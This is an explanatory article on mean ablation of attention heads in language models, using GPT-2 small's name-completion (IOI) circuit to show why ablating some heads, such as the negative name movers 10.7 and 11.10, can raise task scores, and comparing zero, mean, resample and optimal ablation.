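# Mean ablation of attention heads, and why removing heads outside a circuit can improve task performance

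## Attention heads, circuits and the name-completion task

Mean ablation tests what one part of a neural network contributes to a task. Researchers replace the part's output with its average over a set of reference inputs, run the network again, and measure how its performance changes. In language models the part is often an attention head, a small unit that carries information from earlier words of a text to later ones. Removing heads usually makes a model worse at whatever those heads helped with, but sometimes it makes the model better, even when researchers remove most of the heads and keep only the few they believe do the task. A much-studied case is the task of finishing a sentence with the right name in GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019.

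### How a transformer adds up its prediction

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers. The vectors then pass through 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads (144 in all) and an MLP, a block of artificial neurons that works on one token position at a time. Each layer computes something from the vectors it receives and adds the result to them instead of overwriting them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and the layers can affect one another only through it.

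Write $x_i$ for the stream entering layer $i$, $h_{i,j}$ for head $j$ of that layer, and $m_i$ for the output of its MLP. Then

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_j h_{i,j}(x_i) + m_i$$

After the last layer, the stream is the original token vector plus everything that 144 heads and 12 MLPs have added to it.

A head computes its addition to the stream in three steps. At each position $j$, it multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a value vector, $v_j = W_V x_j$. For each position $i$ it writes to, it takes a weighted average of the value vectors at $i$ and all earlier positions, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$. It then multiplies that average by a second matrix, $W_O$, and adds the product to the stream at position $i$. The weights $A_{ij}$ form the attention pattern, which the head computes separately by matching a "query" vector from position $i$ against a "key" vector from each position $j$. The matrices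 that produce the queries and keys therefore determine which positions a head attends to, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it copies from them and in what form. A head that attends strongly to a word can raise or lower that word's probability as the next token, or leave it unchanged.

Because the heads' outputs are added together, researchers can remove one head and leave the others alone. This is easy to get wrong because standard code stacks the $r$ vectors of all the heads in a layer and multiplies the stack by one large matrix, which gives the same sum but mixes the heads along the way. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited a program that was meant to delete a head but zeroed a slice of the layer's output after this mixing. On a word-copying task in GPT-2 small, the effects it measured had almost no correlation (0.057) with those of a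 correct deletion, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

To make a prediction, the model rescales the final vector at the last position and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix. This produces one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Apart from the rescaling, a logit is a linear function of the stream, so it too splits into a sum with one term per head. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for a software library that researchers use to inspect models, lists these terms for GPT-2 small. Only a few heads have large terms, and some of those are negative.

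### The task and its scores

That tutorial retraces *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which set out to explain how GPT-2 small finishes a line like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of "gave" and John is the subject, so the task is called indirect-object identification, or IOI. A model can solve it by finding the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues built their test sentences from 15 templates, filled with random names, places and objects.

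The main score is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the subject's name. Over more than 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small has a mean logit difference of 3.56. The right name has a higher logit than the subject's name in 99.3% of the sentences, and its mean probability is 49%.

The last two figures are compatible because a model can strongly favor the correct name over the other name and still give substantial probability to words that aren't names. For a similar sentence about a bottle of milk, the TransformerLens tutorial prints a logit of 18.09 for "Mary" and 15.35 for "John". The difference is 2.74, and the probabilities are 70% and 4.5%, a ratio of about 15, which is $e^{2.74}$. (A logit difference is always the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so 3.5 corresponds to a ratio of about 33.) Most of the remaining probability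 goes to words like "the", "them" and "his", which would also be grammatical there.

The logit difference isolates the choice between the two names, because any change that raises or lowers both logits equally cancels out. For the same reason, it cannot distinguish a rise in the right name's logit from an equal fall in the wrong name's, or show whether either name is the model's top prediction.

Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the right answer scores highest, so it depends on which alternatives are included. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, ran the IOI task on OLMoE 1B-7B, a larger open model. The right name scored higher than the subject's name on 99.6% of prompts, but higher than every other token in the vocabulary on only 58.6%.

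Accuracy is also coarse because it changes only when the top answer flips. Huang shows that GPT-2 small gets 0.0% on a set of small additions and 99.5% on the word-copying task. No ablation could lower its accuracy on the additions, and removing a head can reduce its confidence on word copying without changing any answers. In both cases, the log-probability of the right answer can still change. On IOI, GPT-2 small's accuracy is already 99.3%, so removing heads can raise it by at most 0.7 points. When removing some heads "improves" performance, nearly all of the improvement must therefore be in the size of the logit difference, and there may be very few additional right answers.

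### Why attention patterns are not enough

The attention pattern is the easiest part of a head to inspect, because it can be plotted as a grid showing which positions the head draws on. In the IOI task, a few late heads attend strongly from the final "to" to "Mary", the right name. The TransformerLens tutorial plots the heads that most help the right name next to those that most hurt it, and both kinds attend to that name. Strong attention to "Mary" therefore doesn't show that a head helps produce the answer, because the sign of the head's effect depends on what it writes.

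A head can also attend strongly to a token and have almost no effect. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes a head in Google's Gemma 7B that seems to respond to apostrophes. Of all the tokens the head can attend to, the marker at the start of the text has the smallest value vector and the apostrophe has the largest. When the head attends mainly to the marker, its output is close to zero, although the grid shows a bright column. Attention to a word also does not guarantee that the head picks up information about that word alone, or at all. By the later layers, for example, the stream at a full stop may hold a summary of the whole sentence.

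Doubts of this kind predate the work on circuits. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that very different attention distributions could yield equivalent predictions. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the attention weights of trained text classifiers to test whether larger weights had larger effects. They sometimes did, but not reliably enough for the weights to indicate importance. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review how results like these led researchers to move from viewing attention to intervening on it, by changing a head's output and checking whether the model's answer changes.

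Xu gives an example where the two approaches give different results. In Pythia 1B, another open model, Xu picked the five heads whose attention at the end of an IOI prompt most favoured the right name over the subject. Mean-ablating all five raised accuracy by 7 percentage points, from a baseline of 90.4%. Ablating random sets of five heads from the same layers raised it by 2.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4.0, so I would not read much into the gain itself.

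The ablation shows that the model's performance did not depend on these heads alone, but they did contribute to it. Ablating the five heads that attended most to the subject's name lowered performance by 33 points, and ablating both groups together lowered it by 53. An experiment that ablates only one group of heads can miss what that group does when another is also ablated.

### Circuits and the two tests

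A circuit is a subset of a model's components that researchers propose carries out a given task. Wang and colleagues treat the model as a graph, with components as nodes and information flow between them as edges, and a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Their IOI circuit has 26 of the 144 heads, each at particular token positions, or 1.1% of all head-position pairs. They left the MLPs in place throughout, so their claim covers only heads.

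*Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) defines two experiments that can test such a claim. The circuit is necessary if performance falls when researchers ablate its heads and keep the rest of the model. It is sufficient if performance holds up when they keep its heads and ablate all the others. Ablating a head means overwriting its output with a stand-in value, which in mean ablation is an average.

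*Distilled Circuits* (2025) reports both tests for a circuit that GPT-2 uses to continue a sequence of numerals. Removing the circuit reduced the mean logit difference from 6.12 to −0.28, so the model slightly favoured the wrong answer. Keeping only the circuit lowered the original score by about 19%. The second result is more informative, because the first follows partly from the search method, which retained only components whose removal lowered the score by at least 20%.

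Chang and Bergen (2025) point out in *Bigram Subnetworks* that a circuit that performs one step of a task is necessary but not sufficient, while a circuit that duplicates work done elsewhere is sufficient but not necessary. Wang and colleagues illustrate the second case with an imaginary model that runs two identical circuits in parallel. Either circuit can do the task alone, so removing one of them has no effect.

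"Sufficient" also has a weaker sense that is easy to confuse with this one. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) imagine a small circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", in which a head passes information to a neuron. Corrupting the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour. If the input is corrupted, restoring only the neuron's output brings back the right answer, because that output already includes everything the head contributed. The neuron is therefore sufficient to restore the answer, even though it needs the head to produce that answer from the text.

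Wang and colleagues ran the stricter test on the IOI circuit by ablating every head outside it. The mean logit difference fell by 0.46, to 87% of the full model's 3.56. They call this comparison faithfulness and define it as the absolute difference between the circuit's score and the model's, so a circuit that scores too high is as unfaithful as one that scores too low by the same amount.

A circuit can score higher than the full model. When Wang and colleagues also removed two particular heads from their circuit, the logit difference rose to 4.07, well above the full model's score. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested four IOI circuits under mean ablation, on a scale where 0 is the score of an empty circuit and 1 is the score of the full model. Two circuits found by automated searches scored 1.167 and 1.486.

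These four circuits made the same choice as GPT-2 small on 97.3–99.5% of the sentences that the model got right, but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong. Ablating the other components had removed whatever causes most of the model's mistakes, so the circuits were not better copies of the model.

Attention heads add their outputs to the residual stream, and some of these outputs lower the right answer's score. Ablating those heads can improve performance by removing their negative contributions. Gains may also have other causes. Later heads read what earlier heads wrote, so ablating one head can change what many others add, and the value that researchers substitute for its output can affect the result.

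## What mean ablation replaces, and what it measures

A head's output changes from one prompt to the next, but part of it usually stays the same. Take one head at one token position and write $a(x)$ for the vector it adds to the residual stream on prompt $x$. Let $\mu$ be the average of that vector over a set of reference prompts. Then

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

where $\delta(x)$ is the deviation, the part of the output that is particular to this prompt. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, use this split to compare the two simplest ways of removing a head. Zero ablation puts a vector of zeros in place of $a(x)$, which removes both $\mu$ and $\delta(x)$. Mean ablation puts $\mu$ there, which removes only $\delta(x)$.

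A late head in the name-completion task might raise the logits of names in general on every prompt, and raise "Mary" most on a prompt about Mary and John. Mean ablation keeps the general increase for names and removes the extra increase for "Mary". Zero ablation removes both, so either loss could explain a drop in performance.

Mean ablation measures how much the model's performance depends on the head's output varying with the prompt. A head that wrote the same large vector on every prompt could be indispensable and still show no effect, because its mean output would equal its actual output.

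The argument for keeping $\mu$ is that the later layers were trained with it present. If a head always adds roughly the same vector, a later neuron can depend on it as a fixed offset, and zeroing the head then shifts that neuron's input on every prompt, whatever the names are. Wang and colleagues say this probably explains their noisy results with zero ablation, and they call zero an arbitrary value. Huang, who used zero ablation, lists the same weakness. No head output exactly zero during training, so some of the measured damage may occur because the input is unfamiliar to the model.

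### The procedure, step by step

The researcher chooses a set of reference prompts (or images, for a model such as CLIP), runs the unmodified model on them, and records the head's output at every token position. The researcher then averages the outputs separately for each position, because a head can matter at one position and not at others. In the IOI task, for example, the heads that detect a repeated name act at the second "John", while the heads that write the answer act at the final "to".

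Token positions are comparable only between sentences with the same template. In "When Mary and John went to the store", the fourth token is the second name. If another template began "Then, Mary and John", its fourth token would be "and", and an average over both would mix a name with a conjunction. Wang and colleagues therefore average only over sentences from the same template, so that each position has the same grammatical role in every sentence and the average preserves that role.

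Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), averaged by position over 20,000 IOI prompts of different lengths. If only one prompt is long enough to reach the last position, the average there is that prompt's own output, and substituting it would give the model information about the prompt. To avoid this, they pooled all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

After storing the averages, the researcher runs the model on a test prompt and replaces the head's output with $\mu$ at each position. This has to happen before the output matrix mixes the heads of a layer, which is the step that went wrong in the program Huang audited. The rest of the model then runs as usual on the altered stream, so the change in the score includes the loss of the head's direct effect on the logits and any change in what later heads and MLPs do.

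When researchers test the IOI circuit, they overwrite the heads outside it. They also overwrite the circuit's heads at positions where those heads have no assigned role.

### Which prompts to average over

Mean ablation removes only what varies across the reference prompts, so the choice of prompts determines what the experiment tests. Wang and colleagues decided against using the IOI task's own sentences, a distribution they call $p_{\text{IOI}}$, because these sentences have too much in common.

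Every sentence in $p_{\text{IOI}}$ contains a name that occurs twice. Some heads detect the repetition at the second "John" and write a signal that later heads use to avoid "John" as the answer. Because every prompt repeats a name, the head's $p_{\text{IOI}}$ average, $\mu$, includes this part of the signal. Replacing the head's output with $\mu$ would therefore leave the model with the information that a name has just been repeated, even though the ablation is meant to remove the head's contribution. The position of the first "John" could also survive, if it were the same in every sentence of a template. That would be a serious problem, because Wang and colleagues found that the later heads depend more on the position of the repeated name than on which name it is.

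They averaged instead over a modified distribution, $p_{\text{ABC}}$. Its sentences use the same templates but with three unrelated random names, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". No name repeats, and no single name is the obvious answer. The grammar is unchanged, so the average still reflects that there is a name at this position and that another should follow the final "to". Substituting this average removes the information about which name was repeated, which the task depends on.

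Other tasks need less care in choosing which prompts to average over. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, studied how GPT-2 small continues text like "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (" with "WVZ". They averaged over the task's own 800 prompts, which removes the correct letters because they vary between prompts, but keeps the common structure of three capitalized words and an open bracket. With every head ablated this way, the correct letter's logit was on average lower than the highest incorrect letter's, so the shared structure evidently did not reveal the answers. Restoring eight heads brought the logit difference back to the full model's level. Keeping the shared structure in the mean could still have hidden the contribution of heads that only detect that structure, since their outputs would be nearly the same on all 800 prompts.

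Averaged over all components, using $p_{\text{ABC}}$ makes little difference. Li and Janson ablated each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLPs separately on the IOI task and measured how far the model's output probabilities moved from their original values. The average change was 0.0405 with means taken over the task's own prompts and 0.0412 with means taken over prompts with the names replaced. But only a handful of heads carry the repetition signal, so an average over all 156 components could hide a larger difference for those heads.

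### A head that contributes −0.8

The reference prompts also determine how much of a head's harmful effect on the score mean ablation removes. Suppose a head's direct effect lowers the logit difference by 0.8 on average. Leaving aside any reaction by later components, zero ablation would raise the score by 0.8, while mean ablation could raise it by anything from nothing to the full 0.8.

If the final rescaling of the stream stays fixed, the head's direct contribution on prompt $x$ is a dot product,

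$$c(x) = a(x) \cdot d(x), \qquad d(x) = u_{\text{right}}(x) - u_{\text{wrong}}(x)$$

where $u_{\text{right}}$ and $u_{\text{wrong}}$ are the unembedding vectors of the right and the wrong answer. Its average over the test prompts is $E[a \cdot d]$. After mean ablation the head writes $\mu$ on every prompt, so the average becomes $\mu \cdot E[d]$. When the reference prompts are the test prompts themselves, $\mu$ equals $E[a]$, and the ablation changes the average contribution by

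$$E[a] \cdot E[d] - E[a \cdot d]$$

This is the negative of a covariance, so mean ablation removes the head's average contribution only to the extent that the head's output varies with the right answer.

Suppose first that the answer pair is fixed, so that "Mary" is right and "John" is wrong on every prompt. Then $d$ is a constant, $E[a \cdot d]$ equals $E[a] \cdot d$, and the change is zero. If the head contributed −1.4 on half the prompts and −0.2 on the other half, it contributes −0.8 on all of them after the ablation.

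Now suppose "Mary" is right on half the prompts and "John" on the other half, and the head lowers the logit of the right name relative to the other. Let $e = u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}$. On the "Mary" prompts, $d = e$ and the head's output satisfies $a \cdot e = -0.8$. On the "John" prompts, $d = -e$ and $a \cdot e = +0.8$, so the contribution is again −0.8. The average of $a \cdot e$ over all prompts is zero, so the mean output contributes nothing to the logit difference on either kind of prompt. Replacing the head's output with the mean therefore raises the average logit difference by 0.8.

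A constant preference for one name does not change this result. If the head also added 0.3 in favor of "Mary" on every prompt, its contributions would be −0.5 on the "Mary" prompts and −1.1 on the "John" prompts, which still average −0.8. After mean ablation, they would be +0.3 and −0.3, which average 0.

When the answers vary but are unbalanced, the result falls between the two extremes. If "Mary" is correct on three quarters of the prompts and the head has no constant preference for either name, the average of $a \cdot e$ is −0.4. The ablated head then contributes −0.4 on the "Mary" prompts and +0.4 on the "John" prompts, which averages to −0.2 over all prompts.

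| How often "Mary" is the right answer | Average contribution before | After mean ablation | After zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| On three quarters of the prompts | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 |
| On half of the prompts | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The IOI task belongs in the last row. Its names are random and each is as likely to be right as wrong, so $E[d]$ is zero. This makes $\mu \cdot E[d]$ zero for any $\mu$, so a late head's direct contribution averages to zero whether the reference distribution is $p_{\text{IOI}}$ or $p_{\text{ABC}}$. The choice between them matters for the earlier heads, which pass on the repetition signal.

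When a task instead uses a fixed pair, with "yes" always scored as the right answer against "no", mean ablation over the task's own prompts cannot remove a head's average direct push toward "no". If the average logit difference still rises, the cause must be something else, such as a change in later heads or in the final rescaling. Removing the push requires reference prompts that don't lead the head to produce it.

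Accuracy can still change with a fixed pair, because it depends on the logit difference on each prompt rather than the average. Suppose the rest of the model contributes +1.0 to the logit difference on every prompt, and the head contributes −1.4 on half of them and −0.2 on the other half. The totals are −0.4 and +0.8, so the model gets half the prompts right. Mean ablation fixes the head's contribution at its mean of −0.8, so every total becomes +0.2 and the model gets every prompt right. Accuracy doubles, while the average logit difference stays at 0.2.

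### Why the mean can be an unusual input

Mean ablation avoids the artificial value of zero, but the average of a head's outputs may also be a vector the head never produces. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), plotted how often each coordinate of the heads' outputs takes each value in RoBERTa, an older language model. Most coordinates cluster symmetrically around zero, so zero, the mean and the most common value are nearly equal. A minority have other distributions, including one with two peaks, neither at zero. The mean of such a coordinate can fall between the peaks, at a value the coordinate rarely takes.

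They proposed using the most common value instead, which they call peak ablation, and compared the methods by ablating randomly chosen coordinates. Ablating half of them reduced Mistral 7B's next-token accuracy from 60.1% to 51.3% with peak ablation, 49.7% with mean ablation and 48.0% with zero ablation. In RoBERTa with 90% of the coordinates ablated, however, zero ablation did best of these three and peak ablation worst. Because these tests used general text and random coordinates, they are weak evidence about mean ablation of a particular head on a narrow task. They do suggest that the mean is often a reasonable replacement, though not necessarily the least harmful one.

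A deeper problem is that later layers, given an average input, do not produce their average output. Suppose a later neuron outputs 0 until its input passes 0.8, and then outputs the excess. If a head sends it 0 on half the prompts and 1 on the other half, the neuron outputs 0 and 0.2, for an average of 0.1. If the head's output is replaced with its mean, 0.5, the neuron outputs 0 on every prompt, so the ablation removes the variation and also lowers the neuron's average output from 0.1 to 0. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant to substitute when the error is a squared distance and everything after the head is linear. But attention patterns, MLPs and rescaling are all nonlinear, and Li and Janson point out that the mean can be an arbitrarily poor substitute in such a network.

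Mean ablation also tends to shorten the vector a head writes. Vectors that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, so $\mu$ is typically shorter than the outputs it replaces. Testing the IOI circuit means replacing the outputs of all 118 heads outside it with their averages. If this shortens the whole stream, the rescaling before the unembedding enlarges everything left in it, including the contributions of the circuit's heads. The logit difference could then grow even if those heads' outputs stay the same.

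Even a typical value for one head can be unusual in combination with the other heads' outputs. On a prompt about Mary, the intact heads write vectors that fit "Mary", while the ablated head writes an average over many names. Li and Janson observe that the components' outputs on a given prompt nearly determine one another, so almost any ablation produces a combination that is new to the model. They do not consider this a problem if the later layers process the substitute just as they would have processed the original output.

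Other interventions can cause such departures too. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examined three common methods, including one that shifts a model's activations along the difference between two averages. All three produced activations measurably different from natural ones, even where the model's behavior looked right. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) addresses the harder problem of telling harmful departures from harmless ones, and builds test cases with known answers.

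### Resampling and optimal constants

Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another prompt, $a(x')$, so the substitute is always a vector that the head produces. Through the direct path it has the same average effect as mean ablation, because the average of $a(x') \cdot d$ over many choices of $x'$ is $\mu \cdot d$. The two methods differ in how later layers process the substitute, since these layers receive a blend of many names under mean ablation but a definite, wrong name under resampling.

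A wrong signal can do more damage than no signal. Li and Janson illustrate this with a classifier that relies on a single component to tell two possible inputs apart. If the component's information disappears, the sensible output is a probability of one half for each label, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If the component instead delivers the signal for the other input, the classifier puts all its probability on the wrong label, and the loss is infinite. They call the first effect deletion and the second spoofing. Spoofing also covers cases where the substituted value conflicts with the rest of the stream and the later layers produce something incoherent.

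Researchers can limit the conflict by taking $x'$ from a closely matched prompt, such as the same sentence with different names. This method, called counterfactual ablation, is a special case of resampling. It keeps most of the context consistent, but researchers have to write matching prompts for each task, and many kinds of text have no natural match. The substitute also depends on the original prompt, so it may still carry useful information about that prompt.

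How much ablation lowers accuracy depends on the source of the replacement values. Pochinkov and colleagues resampled from random characters, random tokens and machine-generated text. With half the coordinates ablated, Mistral's accuracy fell to between 18% and 27%, compared with roughly 50% under mean ablation.

Li and Janson's own proposal, optimal ablation, is to search for the constant that does the least damage. For a component $A$ they define

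$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; E_x\left[ L\big(M_A(x, a),\, M(x)\big) \right]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the full model's output, $M_A(x, a)$ is the output when the component's value is fixed at $a$, and $L$ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. There is no formula for $a^*$, so the mean is used as a starting value and improved by gradient descent.

The argument defines a component's importance by how well the model could have done without it. Removing the component in this sense means replacing its output with a substitute that carries no information about the current prompt. Zero, mean and resample ablation all do this, and so does replacing the output with $a^*$. No such substitute can give a lower average loss than $a^*$, which is by definition the best constant. A randomly drawn value cannot do better, because its expected loss is an average of the losses from individual constants.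 All these methods delete the same information about the prompt, so if one does more damage than $a^*$, the extra damage, called spoofing, must come from the substitute itself.

On the IOI task, this extra damage was most of the total. For the median component, the damage under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resampling. By this reckoning, about two thirds of the damage mean ablation measured for a typical component came from the replacement value, and one third from lost information. The table gives Li and Janson's average damage per component (the distance between the two sets of probabilities, in nats) and how closely each method's ranking of the components agreed with that of counterfactual ablation.

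| Substitute for the component's output | Average damage | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Average over the task's prompts | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Average over prompts with other names | 0.0412 | 0.833 |
| Output on a random task prompt | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Output on the same sentence with other names | 0.0296 | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 0.907 |

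Mean ablation and resampling rank the components about equally well by this standard, and zero ablation is clearly worse. Using means is therefore less of a problem for identifying which heads matter most than for measuring the size of each effect. Effect sizes matter more when many components are ablated together, and scores for whole circuits are also sensitive to the choice of ablation method.

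Optimal ablation also has weaknesses, some of which Li and Janson acknowledge. If a component normally carries strong and exact information, it may have no neutral value, and even the best constant will give the later layers wrong information. The search may also find a constant that activates a route the intact model does not use for the task. Li and Janson think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because keeping many spare mechanisms would waste a model's capacity.

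Another limitation is that the search, by definition, minimizes the damage over the task's own prompts, so $a^*$ can contain anything those prompts have in common, even if it contains no information about the particular prompt. In the IOI task, this includes the fact that a name is repeated, which Wang and colleagues used $p_{\text{ABC}}$ to remove.

The method is also poorly suited to finding heads whose removal helps. Li and Janson measure damage as distance from the full model's own predictions, so an ablation counts as damage whether it makes the right name more or less likely. They chose this measure deliberately because they want a circuit to include the parts of the model that worsen its performance. If a head lowers the right answer's score, the search will favor a constant that preserves as much of that effect as possible.

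### Where zero and mean ablation disagree

Zero ablation and mean ablation sometimes give nearly the same result. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports both for the five heads that matter most for GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, in Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B. Zero-ablating these heads lowered performance by 40.6%, and mean-ablating them lowered it by 36.3%, with standard deviations of about 6 points across samples of the test set. Ablating five random heads lowered it by about 6%. Keeping the important heads' means therefore made little difference, so these heads contributed mostly through the part of their output that changes with the problem.

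A test on Google's Gemma-2-2b in May 2026 gave very different results. It measured the activity of a feature, which is a direction in the residual stream that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, had learned to pick out. The feature was active when a recent word occurred again. Each test prompt was a sequence of random tokens containing a pair A B and, after a short gap, another A. Zero-ablating one head in layer 12 reduced the feature's activity by 57%, which made that head look like its main source. Mean-ablating the same head increased the activity by 7%, and mean-ablating any other head in the layer changed it by no more than about 14%.

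Both methods remove $\delta(x)$ from the head's output, $a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$, but removing $\delta(x)$ alone did not reduce the feature. The 57% drop under the other method must therefore come from also removing $\mu$, the head's average output on the test prompts.

The head may still have something to do with repetition. The average came from the test prompts, and every one of them contains a repeated token. If the head writes a similar repetition signal on all of them, that signal can survive in $\mu$, at least in part, just as the repeated name would survive in an average over $p_{\text{IOI}}$. The constant part could equally be an offset unrelated to repetition that the feature needs to become active. An average over sequences without repetitions would help separate the two explanations. The numbers also come from a single layer of one model, and the two methods did not always give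 different results there. When the experimenter ablated a different head, a second feature, active inside parallel phrases, fell by about 30% under both methods.

A suitable reference distribution is hard to find for long and varied text. Park and colleagues wanted to know whether certain heads that become active after a model is trained to reason matter more for math than heads that were already active. In a pilot on a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, they mean-ablated five heads of each kind, using a separate average for each token position, and tested the model on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions. Ablating either group lowered the score from about 60 to about 50.

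They attribute the lack of separation to the reference average. IOI sentences share a template, but at the five-hundredth token of a written solution, one text may be in the middle of an equation while another is restating the problem, so the average at that position mixes unrelated outputs. For their main experiments they switched to zero ablation, which they describe as a deliberately aggressive test. They take a large drop as evidence only that the model needs those heads when they are removed completely.

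On the same competition problems, zero-ablating the reasoning heads lowered the score from 66.2 to 59.0, while zero-ablating the older heads lowered it to 53.0. Ablating the older heads lowered the score by six points more, the opposite of what one would expect if the reasoning heads mattered more on this test. The pilot's result may reflect a poor reference distribution, or two groups of heads that matter about equally on these problems.

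## Heads that lower the score of the right name in GPT-2 small

Two of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, 10.7 and 11.10, consistently lower the right name's score in the IOI task. The first number in each label is the layer and the second is the head's index within it, both counted from zero. Wang and colleagues found these heads by measuring each head's direct effect on the output, and included both in their 26-head circuit. Layer 11 is the last layer, so 11.10's output doesn't feed into any other head.

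### The 26 heads

On "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the circuit starts at the second "John". Three Duplicate Token Heads attend from there to the first "John" and write that the name has occurred before, and where. Four Induction Heads produce a similar signal indirectly, using the output of two Previous Token Heads, which record at each position what the preceding token was. The residual stream at "went" therefore contains the information that "John" came just before it, and this causes the Induction Heads to attend from the second "John" to "went".

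The Duplicate Token and Induction Heads mostly carry information about position. Wang and colleagues replaced their outputs with outputs from sentences where the repeated name had first appeared in a different place. This lowered the logit difference almost as much as doing the same to the heads that receive the signal. Outputs from sentences with different names in the same places caused less than 8% of that fall.

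The circuit's remaining heads act at the final "to". Four S-Inhibition Heads attend to the second "John" and copy its signal into the residual stream at "to", which reduces later heads' attention to "John". Three Name Mover Heads (9.9, 9.6 and 10.0) then attend to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and raise its logit. The two Negative Name Mover Heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. The other eight are Backup Name Mover Heads, which take over the copying when the Name Movers are ablated.

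Name Movers can also lower the right name's relative score if the signal that guides them is wrong. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs with their outputs on altered sentences. When the new outputs correctly identified the repeated name but pointed to the position of "Mary", the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99. When they also identified the wrong name as the repeated one, it fell to −3.16, because the Name Movers attended to "John" and copied it. The Name Movers' weights were the same throughout, so whether a head helps or hurts on a given prompt depends on its input as well as its weights.

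### Path patching

Since ablating a head also changes what later heads do, Wang and colleagues developed path patching to isolate a head's direct effect and find the heads that write the answer themselves. For the effect of one head on the logits, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on an IOI sentence and on the same sentence with three random names, and store every head's output from both runs.
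2. Run the IOI sentence again, giving the chosen head its output from the random-name sentence and holding every other head at its original output.
3. Let the MLPs and the rescaling steps recompute as usual, and compare the new logit difference with the original one.

Because the other heads keep their original outputs, the change does not affect them. It can affect later MLPs, and the direct effect includes whatever those MLPs do with the head's output. The random names are unrelated to the two names in the score, so the substituted output should favor neither on average. The change in the logit difference is then roughly the head's contribution with its sign reversed.

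Wang and colleagues averaged the result over more than 200 pairs of sentences. Only a few heads in the last layers had large effects. Patching head 9.9, 9.6 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference considerably, so these heads support the right name. Patching head 10.7 or 11.10 raised it considerably.

They then used the same method to trace the circuit backward, measuring how each earlier head affects the Name Movers' queries, which determine where the Name Movers attend. This takes one more run, in which the Name Movers receive the altered queries and the rest of the model recomputes. Four heads had a clear effect through the queries and were named the S-Inhibition Heads. Repeating the method on the S-Inhibition Heads' values led to the heads that detect the repeated name.

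### Copy scores

A head can reduce the logit difference by lowering the logit of "Mary" or by raising the logit of "John", and path patching does not distinguish the two. Wang and colleagues therefore also examined how the heads' weights affect names in general.

A head's copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which the head's output, if it attended only to a name, would place that name among the five tokens with the highest logits. Multiplying the residual stream at the name's position, after the first MLP, by the head's value and output matrices gives this output, which is then converted into logits. All three Name Movers scored above 95%, while the average head scored below 20%.

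For the negative heads, they first reversed the sign of the matrices to test whether a name is among the tokens the head lowers most. Both heads scored 98%, against 12% for an average head. Together with the heads' attention to "Mary", this is good evidence that 10.7 and 11.10 work mainly by lowering the right name's logit rather than raising the wrong one's. The score does not depend on the IOI sentences, so the heads' tendency to lower names' logits is not specific to this task.

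Wang and colleagues suggested that such heads might help the model hedge, since a very confident wrong prediction is costly in training.

### Why removing a negative contribution helps

The logit difference is roughly a sum:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx b + \sum_{h} c_h + \sum_{m} c_m$$

Here $c_h$ is the contribution of head $h$, $c_m$ is that of MLP $m$, and $b$ covers the original token vector and fixed biases. The approximation treats the final rescaling as constant. Suppose two negative heads contribute −0.8 and −0.7, and all the other terms add up to 5.0, for a total of 3.5. Removing the first head gives 4.3, removing the second gives 4.2, and removing both gives 5.0.

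The fixed part of the sum can be large. The TransformerLens tutorial notes that the bias in GPT-2 small's final rescaling step raises the logit of "John" by 1 relative to "Mary" on every prompt. To cancel such preferences, the tutorial uses each pair of names twice, with each name as the right answer once. For one pair, the logit difference was 1.72 when "Dan" was right and 5.28 when "Sid" was right. Neither value is close to the model's usual score, but their average of 3.50 is close to it.

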